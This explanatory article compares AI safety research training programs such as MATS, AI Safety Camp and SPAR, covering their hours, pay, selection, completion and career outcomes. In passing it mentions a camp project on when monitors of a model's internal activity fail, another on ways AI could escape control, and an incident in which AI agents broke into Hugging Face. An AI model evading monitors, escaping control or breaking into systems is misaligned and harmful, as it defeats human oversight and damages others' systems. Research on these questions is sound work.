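# Full-time and part-time programs for entering AI safety research

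## What the two formats ask of people

AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether the system acts against its developers' intentions or a person uses it to do damage. Technical researchers test models for dangerous behavior, look for training methods that make models follow human intentions more reliably, and study what goes on inside models (interpretability). Others work on policy, such as the rules that should govern AI development. Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety research. AI Safety Camp, an online program that forms teams around research projects, accepts people who think aligning an AI with a person's wishes is not too hard, people who think nobody can make a fully autonomous AI safe and so nobody should build one, and people with most views in between.

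People come to the field from mathematics, physics, software, law and security studies, and many have never done research. A short program gives them a mentor, a bounded project and something to show an employer within a few months, whereas a doctorate takes years. It also lets them find out, with fairly little commitment, whether they like the work and are good at it. Sometimes the program helps settle a career change already under way. Erik Leklem, commenting on a funding appeal by AI Safety Camp, wrote that his project there had been a big part of moving him from a U.S. government career in national security and AI governance toward full-time safety work.

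A full-time program takes about 40 hours a week for weeks or months, usually in person and with a stipend. A part-time program fits around a job or studies, usually takes 5 to 20 hours a week, and is usually remote. Here, "participant" means anyone admitted to a program, whether the program calls them a fellow, scholar, mentee or team member, and "mentor" means the more experienced researcher who proposes or supervises the project.

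### Hours, place and pay

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a research fellowship in Berkeley and London. Its next cohort runs from January 19 to April 10, 2027. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, participants commit 40 hours a week for 12 weeks. MATS pays each participant $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total, and covers travel, housing, office space, and weekday lunch and dinner. Participants can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with strategy and stalled projects. Cohort lengths vary, and the one described in MATS's *Autumn 2026* ran for 10 weeks, from September 28 to December 4.

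Other full-time programs differ in length and format. At LASR Labs in London, teams of three or four people spend 13 weeks writing one technical paper, and ERA:AI runs a paid 10-week fellowship in Cambridge, England. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a bootcamp, closer to a course than to a research project. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley lasts five months, and the AI company Anthropic runs the four-month Anthropic Fellows Program.

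The largest part-time program is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which matches applicants with mentors for three-month remote projects. Its spring 2026 round ran from February 16 to May 16 and took 5 to 20 hours a week, depending on the project. According to SPAR's page for mentors, they choose their own mentees, supervise them for 2 to 10 hours a week, and can apply for up to $30,000 per project for research expenses such as computing. AI Safety Camp expects 10 hours a week and a weekly team meeting. A project lead picks the team and guides its work but needs only some research experience, so the lead may have only a little more experience than the participants. TARA is also part-time, but it offers a course instead of a research project, teaching ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays.

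The table gives the formats of five of these programs. The entries for ARENA and Astra come from cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory on a personal website, and their total hours are based on a 40-hour week.

| Program | Hours a week | Length | Total hours | Place | Pay and costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 10 | 14 weeks | 140 | Online | At most a small stipend |
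| SPAR | 5–20 | 13 weeks | 65–260 | Remote | Grants to projects for research expenses |
| MATS | 40 | 12 weeks | 480 | Berkeley or London | $1,600 a week, housing, travel, weekday meals |
| ARENA | 40 | 5 weeks | 200 | London | Travel, accommodation and meals |
| Astra | 40 | 5 months | about 870 | Berkeley | $8,400 a month |

A MATS participant works roughly three and a half times as many total hours as an AI Safety Camp participant. Compared with a SPAR mentee, a MATS participant works a little under twice as many hours if the mentee does 20 hours a week, and more than seven times as many if the mentee does 5. A SPAR mentee at 10 hours a week works 130 hours in total, close to the figure for AI Safety Camp.

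These are hours per person, though, and a project may have several people on it. Four team members at AI Safety Camp give their project 560 hours in total, more than the 480 from one MATS participant working alone. For most experimental work, however, 560 hours spread over evenings by four beginners are probably worth less than 480 consecutive hours from one person, because everyone has to remember where they left off each week and the team has to spend some of its time coordinating.

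The MATS total also leaves out work done after week 12. Participants can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 75% continue, according to MATS (2026). At 40 hours a week, six more months add about 1,040 hours and a full year about 2,080. MATS estimated that around 60% of participants' total time in the program falls in the extension. A paper by a MATS alumnus may therefore rest on 1,500 hours of work or more, in which case comparing it with a SPAR paper as the product of "twelve weeks full-time" greatly understates the hours. Some part-time teams also continue after the official end, usually without a fixed schedule, which makes their hours harder to add up.

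The two formats also overlap somewhat. In mid-January 2026, SPAR's home page listed 5 to 40 hours a week, while the announcement for the same round listed 5 to 20. Thirteen weeks at 40 hours comes to 520 hours, more than the main MATS program. Someone on that schedule would work full-time hours, but remotely and without the housing or the weekly stipend.

### What comes along with the hours

If MATS alumni turned out to do better than SPAR alumni, the cause could be something other than the 480 hours. MATS participants also share an office, meals and housing with their cohort, meet people from other research groups every week, and receive an income that lets them give up other work. Any of these could matter more than the hours. For example, someone who eats lunch every day with researchers who are hiring has a route to a job that someone on a weekly video call lacks.

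Admission differs too. MATS selects in three stages. Applicants first write answers about their background and interests and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who apply for empirical research then take assessments that can include a coding test of three to five hours. Finally, mentors rank the applicants they want, often after interviews and further work tests. At SPAR and AI Safety Camp, the individual mentor or project lead chooses. A SPAR mentor may be just as demanding, but SPAR accepts people from undergraduates to mid-career professionals and requires no earlier research experience. MATS does not require experience in AI safety either, but its applicants go through much more testing.

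Acceptance rates are a poor guide to this. The cleverhack directory repeats figures from a May 2026 LessWrong guide, which puts the rate at 3–10% for selective full-time programs, closer to 20% for part-time remote ones, and near 1.6% for the Anthropic Fellows Program. These figures are second-hand, and the part-time one may already be out of date. Kairos (2026), the organization that runs SPAR, reported 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months before, and expected to accept "well over 500" mentees. If that means 600, one application in ten succeeds, about the same as at the less selective full-time programs. Kairos adds that many of the new applications seem to be of lower quality, so a falling acceptance rate need not mean a stronger intake. Rates also vary widely within a program. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that one project in the fall 2025 round drew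 249 applications, and it recommends applying to less crowded ones.

Applicants also select themselves. A full-time program means leaving a job, pausing a degree or moving abroad, and people with children or a mortgage often cannot do it even with a stipend. Those who do it tend to be committed already. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes Matthew Khoriaty, who turned down a software engineering job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 for a fellowship with the AI safety nonprofit Pivotal at a third of the pay. If he is working on AI safety in two years, the fellowship will be part of the reason, but someone willing to give up that much money would very likely have found another way into the field.

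MATS allows some people to take part at 20 hours a week, with a smaller stipend, and some to take part remotely. But it reserves the shorter week for "exceptionally strong candidates" with other heavy responsibilities, so comparing them with the 40-hour participants would mean comparing groups chosen by different standards. A clean test would randomly assign a single pool of admitted applicants to the formats. ARENA and TARA come closer to a clean comparison than most pairs of programs, because they at least share a curriculum.

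### Finishing, going deep and staying

Programs publish figures on how many people finish and where they go afterward, but comparing those figures requires first defining their terms.

The completion rate is the share of people who started a program and met its requirements for finishing. Dropout means leaving or ceasing to take part before that point. The requirements differ between programs. MATS has traditionally had participants submit a research plan partway through and present their work at a closing symposium. SPAR requires regular written reports and ends with an online Demo Day, and AI Safety Camp ends with team presentations. In remote programs, it can also be hard to tell when someone has dropped out. A volunteer may stop answering messages without ever saying that he has left. If his teammates still present their project at the end, an organizer who counts finished projects rather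 than people will not record the dropout.

Project depth is how far a project gets. It includes the hours spent, whether the team finished its results, and whether it published them. Publication can mean anything from a blog post to a peer-reviewed paper at a major conference.

Conversion is when someone who was not doing full-time AI safety work before a program moves into it afterward. Counting everyone who works in AI safety now would also include people who were in the field when they applied. The baseline is the share of participants who already worked on AI safety or would have done so without the program. Organizers can ask on the application form who already does this work, but they have to estimate who would have started anyway, for instance from what happened to similar applicants they turned down. That comparison is imperfect because the program rejected those applicants for a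 reason, so there may be a selection effect, meaning a difference in results that comes from who got in and not from what the program did for them.

The share of alumni reported to work in AI safety can be much higher than the share a program brought into the field. Suppose that a program surveys its 100 alumni. Sixty reply, and 48 of those say that they work in AI safety, so the organizers announce that 80% of alumni work in the field. Because nothing is known about the other 40, the true share could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. The lower half of that range is more likely, because people who left the field have less reason to answer. If 12 of the 40 work in safety, the total is 60 alumni out of 100. Suppose that, according to their application forms, 25 of the 60 already had safety jobs when they joined, and that another 15 would have moved into the field anyway, perhaps a few months later.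 The baseline is then 40%, and the program has added 20 people to the field. That is still a good result for a few months' work, but it is a quarter of the announced figure.

In January 2026, MATS wrote that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. By August, its figure was 75%, covering only alumni who had graduated before 2026. The two percentages don't show a decline because they cover different groups, and neither announcement included a response rate or a baseline. It is also unclear how MATS classifies alumni who are still on an extension that it funds itself. Counting them as working in AI safety would be reasonable, but it would show little about whether anyone else wanted to hire them.

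Kairos instead searched for past participants in all its programs, which include SPAR and a scheme for university groups, and identified around 80 who went on to full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations. An AI agent did the search, and staff then checked each case by hand against what Kairos calls a relatively high bar for which employers count. Unlike a survey, this method doesn't depend on replies, but it probably undercounts because a search misses people who leave little trace online. The announcement doesn't give the total number of participants. Eighty hires would be impressive out of a few hundred participants, but much less so out of several thousand. Kairos believes its programs deserve most of the credit for a large fraction of these moves, partly because many of the people had been through no other AI safety program and partly because of surveys before and after. The first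 reason is weak, since someone who has only done SPAR might otherwise have applied to MATS.

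## AI Safety Camp: from a ten-day in-person camp to three months online

AI Safety Camp began in 2018 with ten days of full-time, in-person research. Since 2020 it has run mainly online and part-time. Because it has used both formats, its history is the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison of the two, although much else changed in the same years.

### Ten days under one roof

The founders' proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, presented the camp as a fairly easy way for people unsure about research to try it without committing to a PhD or master's program. They planned a small test event in Gran Canaria from April 12 to 22, 2018, then a few months in which teams would refine projects online, then a larger camp that summer. The test event became the first camp. The organizers accepted 25 people, 21 of whom could come, and five teams prepared online for about six weeks before meeting.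 Most organizers were exhausted by the end, so some participants took over and ran the second camp near Prague that October.

AI Safety Camp scheduled its Prague camp as seven weeks of online preparation in groups of three to five, followed by ten days together. Each team aimed to publish a paper, a long blog post or a code repository. Participants proposed research topics, voted on them and formed teams around the popular ones. Twenty-one people filled out the feedback form afterward. Several compared the ten days to a hackathon, and one wrote that a team could expect results good enough to present but not to publish.

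The founders expected participants to prepare for five to ten hours a week. Seven weeks of preparation, plus ten days of camp at eight or nine hours a day, comes to 115 to 160 hours. The current program takes about 140 hours, so the change of format spread the hours out more than it cut them.

### Online, with project leads

The third camp took place in a Spanish hotel in 2019. AI Safety Camp then announced one for Toronto in 2020. Attendance would be free, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that often supports AI safety work, would pay for room and board. When COVID struck, the organizers quickly moved the fourth edition online.

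The online format kept changing after that. AI Safety Camp says one early virtual edition had six teams working for four months. Up to the fifth edition, participants mostly chose their own topics, and teams could consult mentors. For the sixth, people applied to work on a problem that a mentor had picked, although at least half the teams ended up taking a different angle from the one the mentor had planned. The organizers planned to hold the seventh edition in person, over about two months.

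Project leads now propose the projects. AI Safety Camp accepts leads who, for example, are a year into a PhD or have completed a program such as MATS or an earlier camp. The organizers take their applications in September, help them improve their proposals in October, and open applications for team members in November. In December the leads interview applicants and choose their teams, which work from mid-January to mid-April. According to AI Safety Camp, giving individual feedback on every proposal takes more staff time than anything else and is the main limit on the program's size.

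AI Safety Camp asked team members for at least 10 hours a week in 2023. The minimum fell to 5 in 2024, though some projects required more, and was back to 10 by the 11th edition.

| Edition | When | Format | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | April 2018 | Ten days in Gran Canaria | 21 attended |
| 2nd | October 2018 | Ten days near Prague | 21 feedback forms |
| 3rd | 2019 | In person, Spain | – |
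| 4th | 2020 | Online | 32 team members |
| 8th | 2023 | Online, at least 10 hours a week | 14 teams |
| 9th | January–April 2024 | Online, at least 5 hours a week | 159 participants |
| 10th | January–April 2025 | Online | 32 projects, 405 applications |
| 11th | January–April 2026 | Online, 10 hours a week | 27 public projects |

Two people ran the ninth edition, the largest until then. An earlier post by the organizers counted 130 participants rather than 159, on 26 projects. Holton and Yagudin, who assessed the camp for its organizers in January 2024, also counted 130, excluding project leads. The other 29 are therefore probably the leads, with a few projects having more than one.

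AI Safety Camp received 405 applications for the 32 projects in its tenth edition. Applications were up 65% from the year before and projects 19%, so the ninth edition must have drawn about 245 applications. If each application came from a different person, roughly half of the ninth edition's applicants got a place, and about 40% of the tenth's would have, assuming five members per team. An alumnus recalled an admission rate of about 80% in 2018, when few people had heard of the field and those who applied were serious about it.

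The organizers projected that they could scale to 40 projects for the 11th edition, but the camp's website listed 27. According to the camp's descriptions, one team aimed to simulate a market in permits for large training runs, and another to find out when the simple classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity fail. A third planned a YouTube channel of short videos about the risk of losing control of AI, with a target of 1,000 subscribers, so a count of research papers would miss some of the teams' work.

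### Dropout, money and stipends

The organizers have published no dropout figures by team or by edition, so the camp's completion rate is unknown. According to AI Safety Camp, all 14 teams in 2023 presented their findings at the final online weekend, though some members may have left before then. The lead of the largest team fell ill at the start, and its 11 members carried on with six smaller projects. People also dropped out of the ten-day Prague camp, which was held in the countryside. One participant there praised a teammate for continuing to work hard after they had "effectively lost half our team". Others mentioned a teammate who never arrived, one who lost interest, and one who abandoned the project while sharing a bedroom with a member of his former team. The answers are anonymous and grouped by question, so some may describe the same case. One participant recommended teams of four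 because somebody would probably leave.

The organizers proposed stipends as a remedy. In early 2025 they asked donors for $70,000 to run the next edition with 35 projects, or $300,000 to run 40 projects and pay stipends. Each lead would get $1,500 and each team member $1,000 if they said the money would help their work. The organizers argued that stipends free young researchers from side jobs and act as a commitment device, meaning something accepted in advance that makes it harder to quit later. The effect on side jobs would be modest, since $1,000 for 140 hours is about $7 an hour, compared with $40 at MATS. The effect on commitment depends on whether people who quit lose the money, which the organizers did not explain.

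Two former leads commented on that appeal. Chris Leong wrote that his stipend had lowered his stress about money and let him concentrate on the project. He credited the weekly meetings, which cost nothing, with getting him to do work he would otherwise have put off. Tristan Williams thought it was reasonable to doubt that stipends make sense, but wanted donors to pay the organizers. Nobody has published dropout rates for paid and unpaid participants. The camp pays leads first, then team members in low-income countries, and everyone else only if money remains. Comparing paid and unpaid participants therefore wouldn't be a fair test of stipends, because leads and ordinary members have different reasons to stay.

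AI Safety Camp often had no money left for stipends. A confirmed stipend grant fell through before the 2023 edition, and by the end of the ninth edition the stipend fund was empty or nearly so. The organizers had started that edition without funding for their own salaries. They estimated that a minimal online edition would cost $58,000, including $56,000 to pay two people for four months. For the 12th edition, the camp sought up to $126,000 for basic operations, including as much as $1,000 per project for tools and computing, and another $54,000 to plan further ahead. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that had supported several projects begun at the camp, agreed to match donations made by the end of March 2026.

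### Forty-three jobs out of how many?

In the same 2025 appeal, the organizers credited alumni with 43 jobs in AI safety and 10 new organizations, and counted $1.4 million in grants to projects that started at the camp. They did not say how many people had taken part. Holton and Yagudin used a total of 249 participants, which cannot include the ninth edition because they asked people about their work after the camp, and that edition had only just begun. Adding its 159 participants gives about 400, counting people who came twice as two. That would be about one job for every ten participants.

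The number of jobs is uncertain. The organizers' itemized list marks only 29 positions as jobs, so the figure of 43 must also include some of the founders, interns, visiting scholars and contractors on the list. The list leaves out any positions the organizers don't know about. It also includes a job at OpenAI, although the organizers consider positions there net negative.

The itemized grants add up to $1.38 million across 11 projects, and three of those projects received 83% of the money. One team from 2023 received $594,000. It drafted text for the safety standards that support the EU's AI Act, and its work grew into an organization called AI Standards Lab. Ariel Gil, who was on the team, guessed that without the camp he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later. A funder who supports the camp is therefore betting on a few projects doing very well, and the average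 grant is a poor guide to what a team can expect.

Holton and Yagudin estimated how many researchers the camp had added to the field. Among 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions, all online, they found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety afterward but not before, not counting work from the camp project itself. After they removed people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, eight (7.9%) remained who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. They settled on a range of 5–10%, with 70% confidence. Assuming a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000 and about 100 participants, they estimated a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, although the extremes of their assumptions give $6,000 to $60,000.

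Their survey results were more favorable. Of the 24 people who replied, about a tenth of all participants, 17 worked on AI safety or had side projects in it, and 4 said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, those 4 would be 1.6% of participants. Holton and Yagudin sensibly preferred the figure from the people they had looked up. That figure is also imperfect, because publication is a rough sign of a career and someone with no earlier publications may have been heading for AI safety anyway.

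The assessment was not fully independent. The organizers paid Arb Research, the authors' firm, $10,000 for it and commented on it before publication. Arb's two directors, one of them Yagudin, are alumni of the camp, and the firm appears on the camp's list of organizations founded by alumni. The other director was among the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. Holton, who did the investigation, had no connection to the camp and wrote that he had expected to find almost no real career changes. The method is simple enough for someone else to repeat, which is a better safeguard against bias than his independence.

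### The 2024 dispute over quality

Early in 2024 the organizers warned that they could not run a tenth edition without donations, and people in the field began to argue online about whether the camp was still good. One alignment researcher thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had turned it down for a good reason. He argued that MATS had become more prestigious, so the camp could no longer expect the best applicants. Only two of the papers the organizers listed dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and the other at a conference workshop. He also objected to counting new researchers, because a few people produce most of the valuable research and counting them gives everyone equal weight.

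An alumnus who worked at Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception, replied that the list had only eight papers since 2018. That is about one and a half a year before 2022 and one a year afterward, too few to show a decline. But the camp was growing, so the number of papers per participant probably fell by more. He added that four of the six people on his team had been through the camp and that he might never have entered the field without it.

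The organizers rejected the comparison with MATS. Linda Linsefors, who ran the ninth edition with Remmelt Ellen, agreed that the camp's participants were weaker on average but said this was deliberate, because MATS takes the strongest applicants and the best-known mentors and leaves hundreds of people worth teaching and dozens who would be glad to lead a project. Some of the camp's participants later got into MATS, so in her view the camp finds people whom selective programs don't yet recognize. Ellen added that the organizers did not focus on publishing in highly selective journals or conferences, and pointed to about 50 outputs, including blog posts. One reader who had at first found the criticism helpful wrote that the replies had changed their mind, and that the lack of papers was unsurprising in a program for beginners.

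A person who had evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund gave more specific evidence of a decline. He reviewed the leads and teams for an upcoming online edition, probably the 2023 one, and was unexcited about almost all of them. He considered funding only the few he liked, then recommended against a grant. He was still happy with the fund's grants to earlier camps but thought the new leads were much worse. This was one person's opinion of proposals, formed before any of the teams had started work, and it depended on his view of which research is worth doing. Ellen believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe and selected projects aimed at stopping its development, which the organizers say held little interest for the evaluator. But he had looked at the projects one by one, whereas much of the praise came from alumni of earlier editions describing their own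 experience.

The critic also compared a post by a 2023 team, on how an AI system should act when it is uncertain about its goals, with one of his own. He judged the team's post slightly worse and estimated that it had taken 24 person-weeks, compared with nine for his. A member of the team put the figure at 12 to 15 person-weeks and said that the team had spent much of that time learning the subject. The member had worked about 10 hours a week and found it difficult to do the work part-time. By the member's estimate, the team spent somewhat more time than the critic on a post he judged slightly worse, which is a small gap for beginners learning the subject part-time.

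### What about 100 hours is good for

An independent alignment researcher had already interviewed some participants and mentors from the earlier editions about what participants get from the camp. Teams in those editions spent about a hundred hours on a project. He had expected the camp's value to come mostly from showing employers what one can do and from the research itself. After the interviews, he attributed 35% of the value to finding out whether one is suited to the work, 30% to having something to show, and only 15% to the research. Everyone he asked acknowledged choosing projects to fit the short camp. They wanted to make something they could be proud of, and often learned more about themselves than about AI. Some decided that alignment research was not for them, which he counted as a success.

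These percentages are one person's impression from an unstated number of conversations, though Ellen, who had coordinated the camp, said they matched his own. The 2023 teams' work also fits the percentages. The team whose post the critic had judged spent most of its time discussing foundations. Another surveyed how the brain represents human values and was still writing its report when the camp ended. A third worked out ways AI could escape control and turned two of them into stories. Most teams were still working on their projects. A newcomer can learn in a hundred hours whether research suits them, but finishing a paper usually takes longer.

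He also learned from the interviews that mentors had mattered less than he expected. Unless a mentor put in many hours, the participants made the decisions and the mentor mostly commented on the final draft. The camp has since started recruiting leads who work on the projects themselves, which might help more than extra hours from mentors would.

### Why the change of format proves little

When a donor asked in 2025 whether the camp had been getting worse, Ellen answered that he thought the third and fourth editions were the lowest in quality. The third was the last of the original in-person camps, and he was burned out while running it. The fourth was the first online camp, because COVID forced a move at short notice. Both had very small budgets. Their problems therefore had little to do with format. Ellen was asking for money at the time, which gave him a reason to place the low point in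 the past, but burnout and a rushed move would hurt any program.

The grant totals don't support a simple ranking of the editions either. Projects from the third camp later received $240,000, more than those from the fourth, fifth and sixth combined, but all of it went to one project. Comparing the first two camps with recent ones avoids the bad years, but those camps differ in other ways. The camp grew from about 20 people to 159, and topics came from project leads with written plans instead of a vote by participants. The applicants also changed as AI safety went from an obscure interest to a field with a choice of programs. Holton and Yagudin left the in-person camps out of their main estimate partly for this reason, so their 5–10% has no in-person figure to compare it with.

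Participants disagree about how much meeting in person matters. One alumnus commented that the camp had mainly given him the confidence to think of himself as someone who could do this research. He guessed that a camp builds this confidence 20 times better in person, and that perhaps a quarter of his cohort had needed it. The researcher who interviewed participants found that they cared little about meeting in person and tended to think they would prefer a remote camp, although they had not tried both. Ellen suggested that it depends on the project, because machine learning teams manage well online while conceptual work gains more from chance conversations and a flip chart.

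The feedback from Prague offers a cleaner comparison because the same 21 people worked on the same projects first online and then in person. On average, they rated the online preparation 3.33 out of 5 and the ten days in person 4.48. Some complained that it was hard to do mathematics over the internet, that teams became uncoordinated when members traveled or got busy, and that nobody knew who was responsible for keeping the work on track. They filled out the form after ten days of shared meals, hikes and late-night research, which probably raised the second score. The organizers have since addressed several of the complaints by giving each online team a lead, a coordinator, a written plan and a weekly meeting. The Prague teams could not count on any of these while they prepared.

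## SPAR: part-time mentoring at large scale

SPAR started in spring 2023, five years after AI Safety Camp. For spring 2026 SPAR listed 137 projects, about five times the camp's 27 public ones. The camp's organizers say that giving feedback on every proposal limits the camp's size. SPAR leaves most decisions to the mentors, so each extra project adds much less work for its staff.

### A student project in Berkeley

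The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS), a student group at UC Berkeley, started SPAR for students who had taken an introductory AI safety course and were ready for more. Other university groups had tried small research programs but had run short of mentors and organizers' time. BASIS borrowed SPAR's design and name from a program at Stanford. According to BASIS's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* (2023), 12 researchers from organizations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research (a nonprofit AI safety lab), and CHAI (UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI) proposed projects for the first round.

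Mentors accepted 38 applicants, 17 of the 34 from Berkeley (50%) and 21 of the 62 from elsewhere (34%), though they saw the Berkeley applications first. Berkeley students could earn research credit, and participants who had never studied AI safety had to take the group's own course.

BASIS also set a lower bar for mentors than MATS did. Well-established researchers led most MATS groups, but BASIS thought graduate students and MATS participants could supervise undergraduates if they had a good project. Four of the 11 projects on its list had a mentor affiliated with MATS. This decision probably did more than any other to make SPAR's later growth possible, since the field has far more doctoral students than senior researchers.

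The organizers reported several problems. They began preparing only about a month before the semester, which left little time to advertise. One of them had expected three to five projects, but there were a dozen. One person did most of the work, much of which was passing emails between applicants and mentors. BASIS had not applied for funding, so it couldn't promptly reimburse teams for computing. It also left mentors to run their projects on their own during the semester, unlike the organizers of a similar program in Oxford, who helped assign tasks. This saved time but made it harder to notice when a project was going off track and step in.

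Student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford then ran the program together. They invited students from around the world and planned two waves of applications to fit semester and quarter calendars, according to *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*, a SPAR web page from that period. Mentors still faced almost no screening. According to SPAR's *Information on being a mentor*, written for the 2024 rounds, the organizers expected to host every proposal and would contact a mentor privately if a project fell outside the guidelines. Kairos, a new nonprofit, took over SPAR later that year, when the program was on its fifth iteration.

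### From 46 projects to 137

| Round | Projects | Participants | Applicants | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | about 12 | 38 | 96 | 40% |
| Spring 2025 | 46 | – | – | – |
| Fall 2025 | 80 | 309 | – | between 13% and 33% |
| Spring 2026 | 137 | over 400 | about 2,400 | about 17% |
| Latest, 2026 | – | over 500 expected | 6,000 | about 10% |

SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025. For the fall, it advertised more than 80 projects and expected to accept over 200 people. It ended up with 309, from 55 countries. When announcing a large grant, Kairos (2026) wrote that SPAR had grown fivefold since the takeover. If the latest round has a little over 500 participants, SPAR had about 100 in 2024.

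*SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) describes the spring round as the largest of any AI safety research fellowship so far. SPAR wrote that the round was about 50% larger than the fall one and that it had not changed its admission bar for mentors. About 58 projects were on aligning, testing or controlling AI systems, 45 on policy and governance, 21 on security and 18 on interpretability. SPAR added biosecurity for the first time, with 11 projects, and had a few more on the philosophy of AI and the welfare of AI systems. These numbers add up to more than the total of 137 projects, so some projects must count under several headings. The remote format limits SPAR's biosecurity work, and SPAR tells mentors that it typically won't accept projects that involve laboratory work.

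Applications have grown faster than places. Kairos wrote that many recent applicants mention developments that got them interested, such as Anthropic's model Claude Mythos or the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the new applications seem weaker, but Kairos also sees more strong ones than before, so mentors can be more selective.

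### How a round works

In the spring 2026 round, mentors submitted proposals between November 5 and December 5 and heard back on December 15. Participants applied from December 17 to January 14, mentors chose participants by early February, and work began on February 16. SPAR has become stricter about mentors since 2024. It now looks for research experience equal to that of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS participant, which is more than AI Safety Camp asks of its project leads. Senior graduate students and professional researchers can propose any project within SPAR's areas. Junior graduate students and MATS participants have to stay close to their existing research, and SPAR accepts undergraduates as mentors only in exceptional cases.

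People apply to specific projects, and each mentor independently judges the applications to their own project. Mentors decide what to ask, whom to interview and how many people to take. A mentor who finds nobody suitable can cancel the project.

According to its website from around the start of 2025, SPAR expected teams to meet weekly, see their mentor every week or two, and keep a shared task list. Reports were due midway and at the end. In spring 2024, the midterm report was due on April 12 and the final report on May 31, with a feedback report due three days after each. Mentors in the current version still get regular written reports on their participants' progress. The round ends with Demo Day, an online conference where teams present posters and short talks, with a career fair that includes organizations such as Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can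 do. In one recent year, SPAR gave out $7,000 in prizes at Demo Day.

The earlier site listed a commitment of 4 to more than 20 hours a week, about the same as now. Participants could join several projects, and an organizer would check on anyone whose commitments added up to more than 30 hours. SPAR told mentors that a whole team might put in 5 to 100 hours a week, which is 65 to 1,300 hours over 13 weeks. The smallest projects therefore take less than two weeks of full-time work by one person, and the largest take nearly three times the hours that a MATS participant works in the main program.

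The fall 2025 round had 309 participants on 80 projects, or about four per project. A mentor who spends two hours a week on a team of four has half an hour for each person, and one who spends ten hours has two and a half hours for each. The minimum at MATS is about an hour, so a SPAR participant with a generous mentor may get more mentor time than someone at MATS, but SPAR has offered less help than MATS to participants whose mentors are busy.

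### Who gets in

SPAR says many participants have never done research before. In 2023, however, successful applicants tended to have good research experience in machine learning, and most projects called for a strong background in it. By about 2025, SPAR was telling mentors not to expect research experience by default. But mentors choose their mentees, and a mentor with dozens of applications will usually prefer someone who has done research. Neither SPAR nor Kairos has published figures on how much experience admitted applicants had, so it is unclear whether beginners still have a good chance now that there are 6,000 applicants.

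SPAR's advice suggests that preparation matters a great deal. According to SPAR, mentors often want specific expertise, such as economics, a particular programming language or experience with fine-tuning models. Research experience always helps, and SPAR recommends that technical applicants work through the ARENA curriculum and try to reproduce published papers. Someone who has done both already has relevant skills, even if they have never had a research job.

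Demand varies widely between projects. In fall 2025, the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. If each took four people, the first accepted fewer than 2% of its applicants and the second 80%. Well-known mentors and prestigious organizations attract the most applicants. Reading 249 applications at five minutes each would take more than 20 hours, twice the weekly maximum that SPAR asks of mentors. SPAR helps mentors screen applicants when they need it, and Kairos has been automating much of that work. SPAR also puts a "Fewer applications" badge on less crowded projects, but warns that these can fill quickly once people notice the badge.

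Applicants who applied to one or two projects in fall 2025 had a 13% chance of getting into at least one. The figure was 20% for three to five applications and 33% for six to ten. SPAR takes this as a reason to apply widely, and more applications probably do help. But people who sent more applications had less success with each one. Assuming each of a person's applications had the same chance, someone who sent eight and had a 33% chance overall had about a 5% chance with each, compared with about 9% for someone who sent one or two. People who apply to only a couple of projects may choose the ones that suit them best. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as how much they want a place, so we can't tell from these figures what would happen if a given applicant sent more.

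### Low cost per participant

In January 2026, Kairos had three staff, who ran both SPAR and Pathfinder, a program that gives money and mentoring to organizers of university AI safety groups. Kairos describes its strategy up to then as building programs in which each additional participant costs little. SPAR suits this strategy because it needs no housing or offices. SPAR (2025) called itself a volunteer program, and as of about 2025 it paid neither mentors nor participants, although it covered computing for some projects. By comparison, MATS would have to pay $9.6 million in stipends alone to give 500 people its 12-week program at the current rate.

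SPAR's staff have little time for any one participant. For a while Kairos relied partly on contractors. In fall 2025 it advertised for one to organize workshops, help with Demo Day and meet participants one-on-one, at $25 to $45 an hour for at least seven hours a week. Seven hours a week is very little for more than 300 participants. In its 2026 job advertisement *Head of SPAR*, Kairos acknowledged that SPAR had outgrown its staff. It was considering stipends for mentors and participants, a third round each year, and research managers.

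Kairos changed its strategy in February 2026 and later received $50 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, to fund all its programs for two years. SPAR has a new lead and plans to follow up with participants more and to hire research managers to support new or less experienced mentors. Kairos still wants to use staff time sparingly but no longer wants to limit spending on things such as computing. Research managers would deal with the problem that BASIS described in 2023, when nobody was responsible for noticing that a project had gone wrong.

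One commenter on the announcement worried that Kairos was spreading itself thin and guessed that it was overestimating how clear the criteria for success were in each new area. Another warned it against growing too fast. SPAR has already finished several rounds under Kairos, so its results should be clearer than those of the new programs.

### Papers and completion

According to SPAR, most projects lead to published papers or preprints with participants among the authors. If that holds for the fall 2025 round, the round produced more than 40 papers. SPAR has not published a count or a full list of papers by round, and its website shows only a selection. Preprints don't require peer review, so the claim could be true even if the papers vary a great deal in quality. SPAR also mentions coverage in TIME and acceptances at ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences. It doesn't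 give numbers for these or say whether the papers were in the main conferences or their workshops, which are easier to get into.

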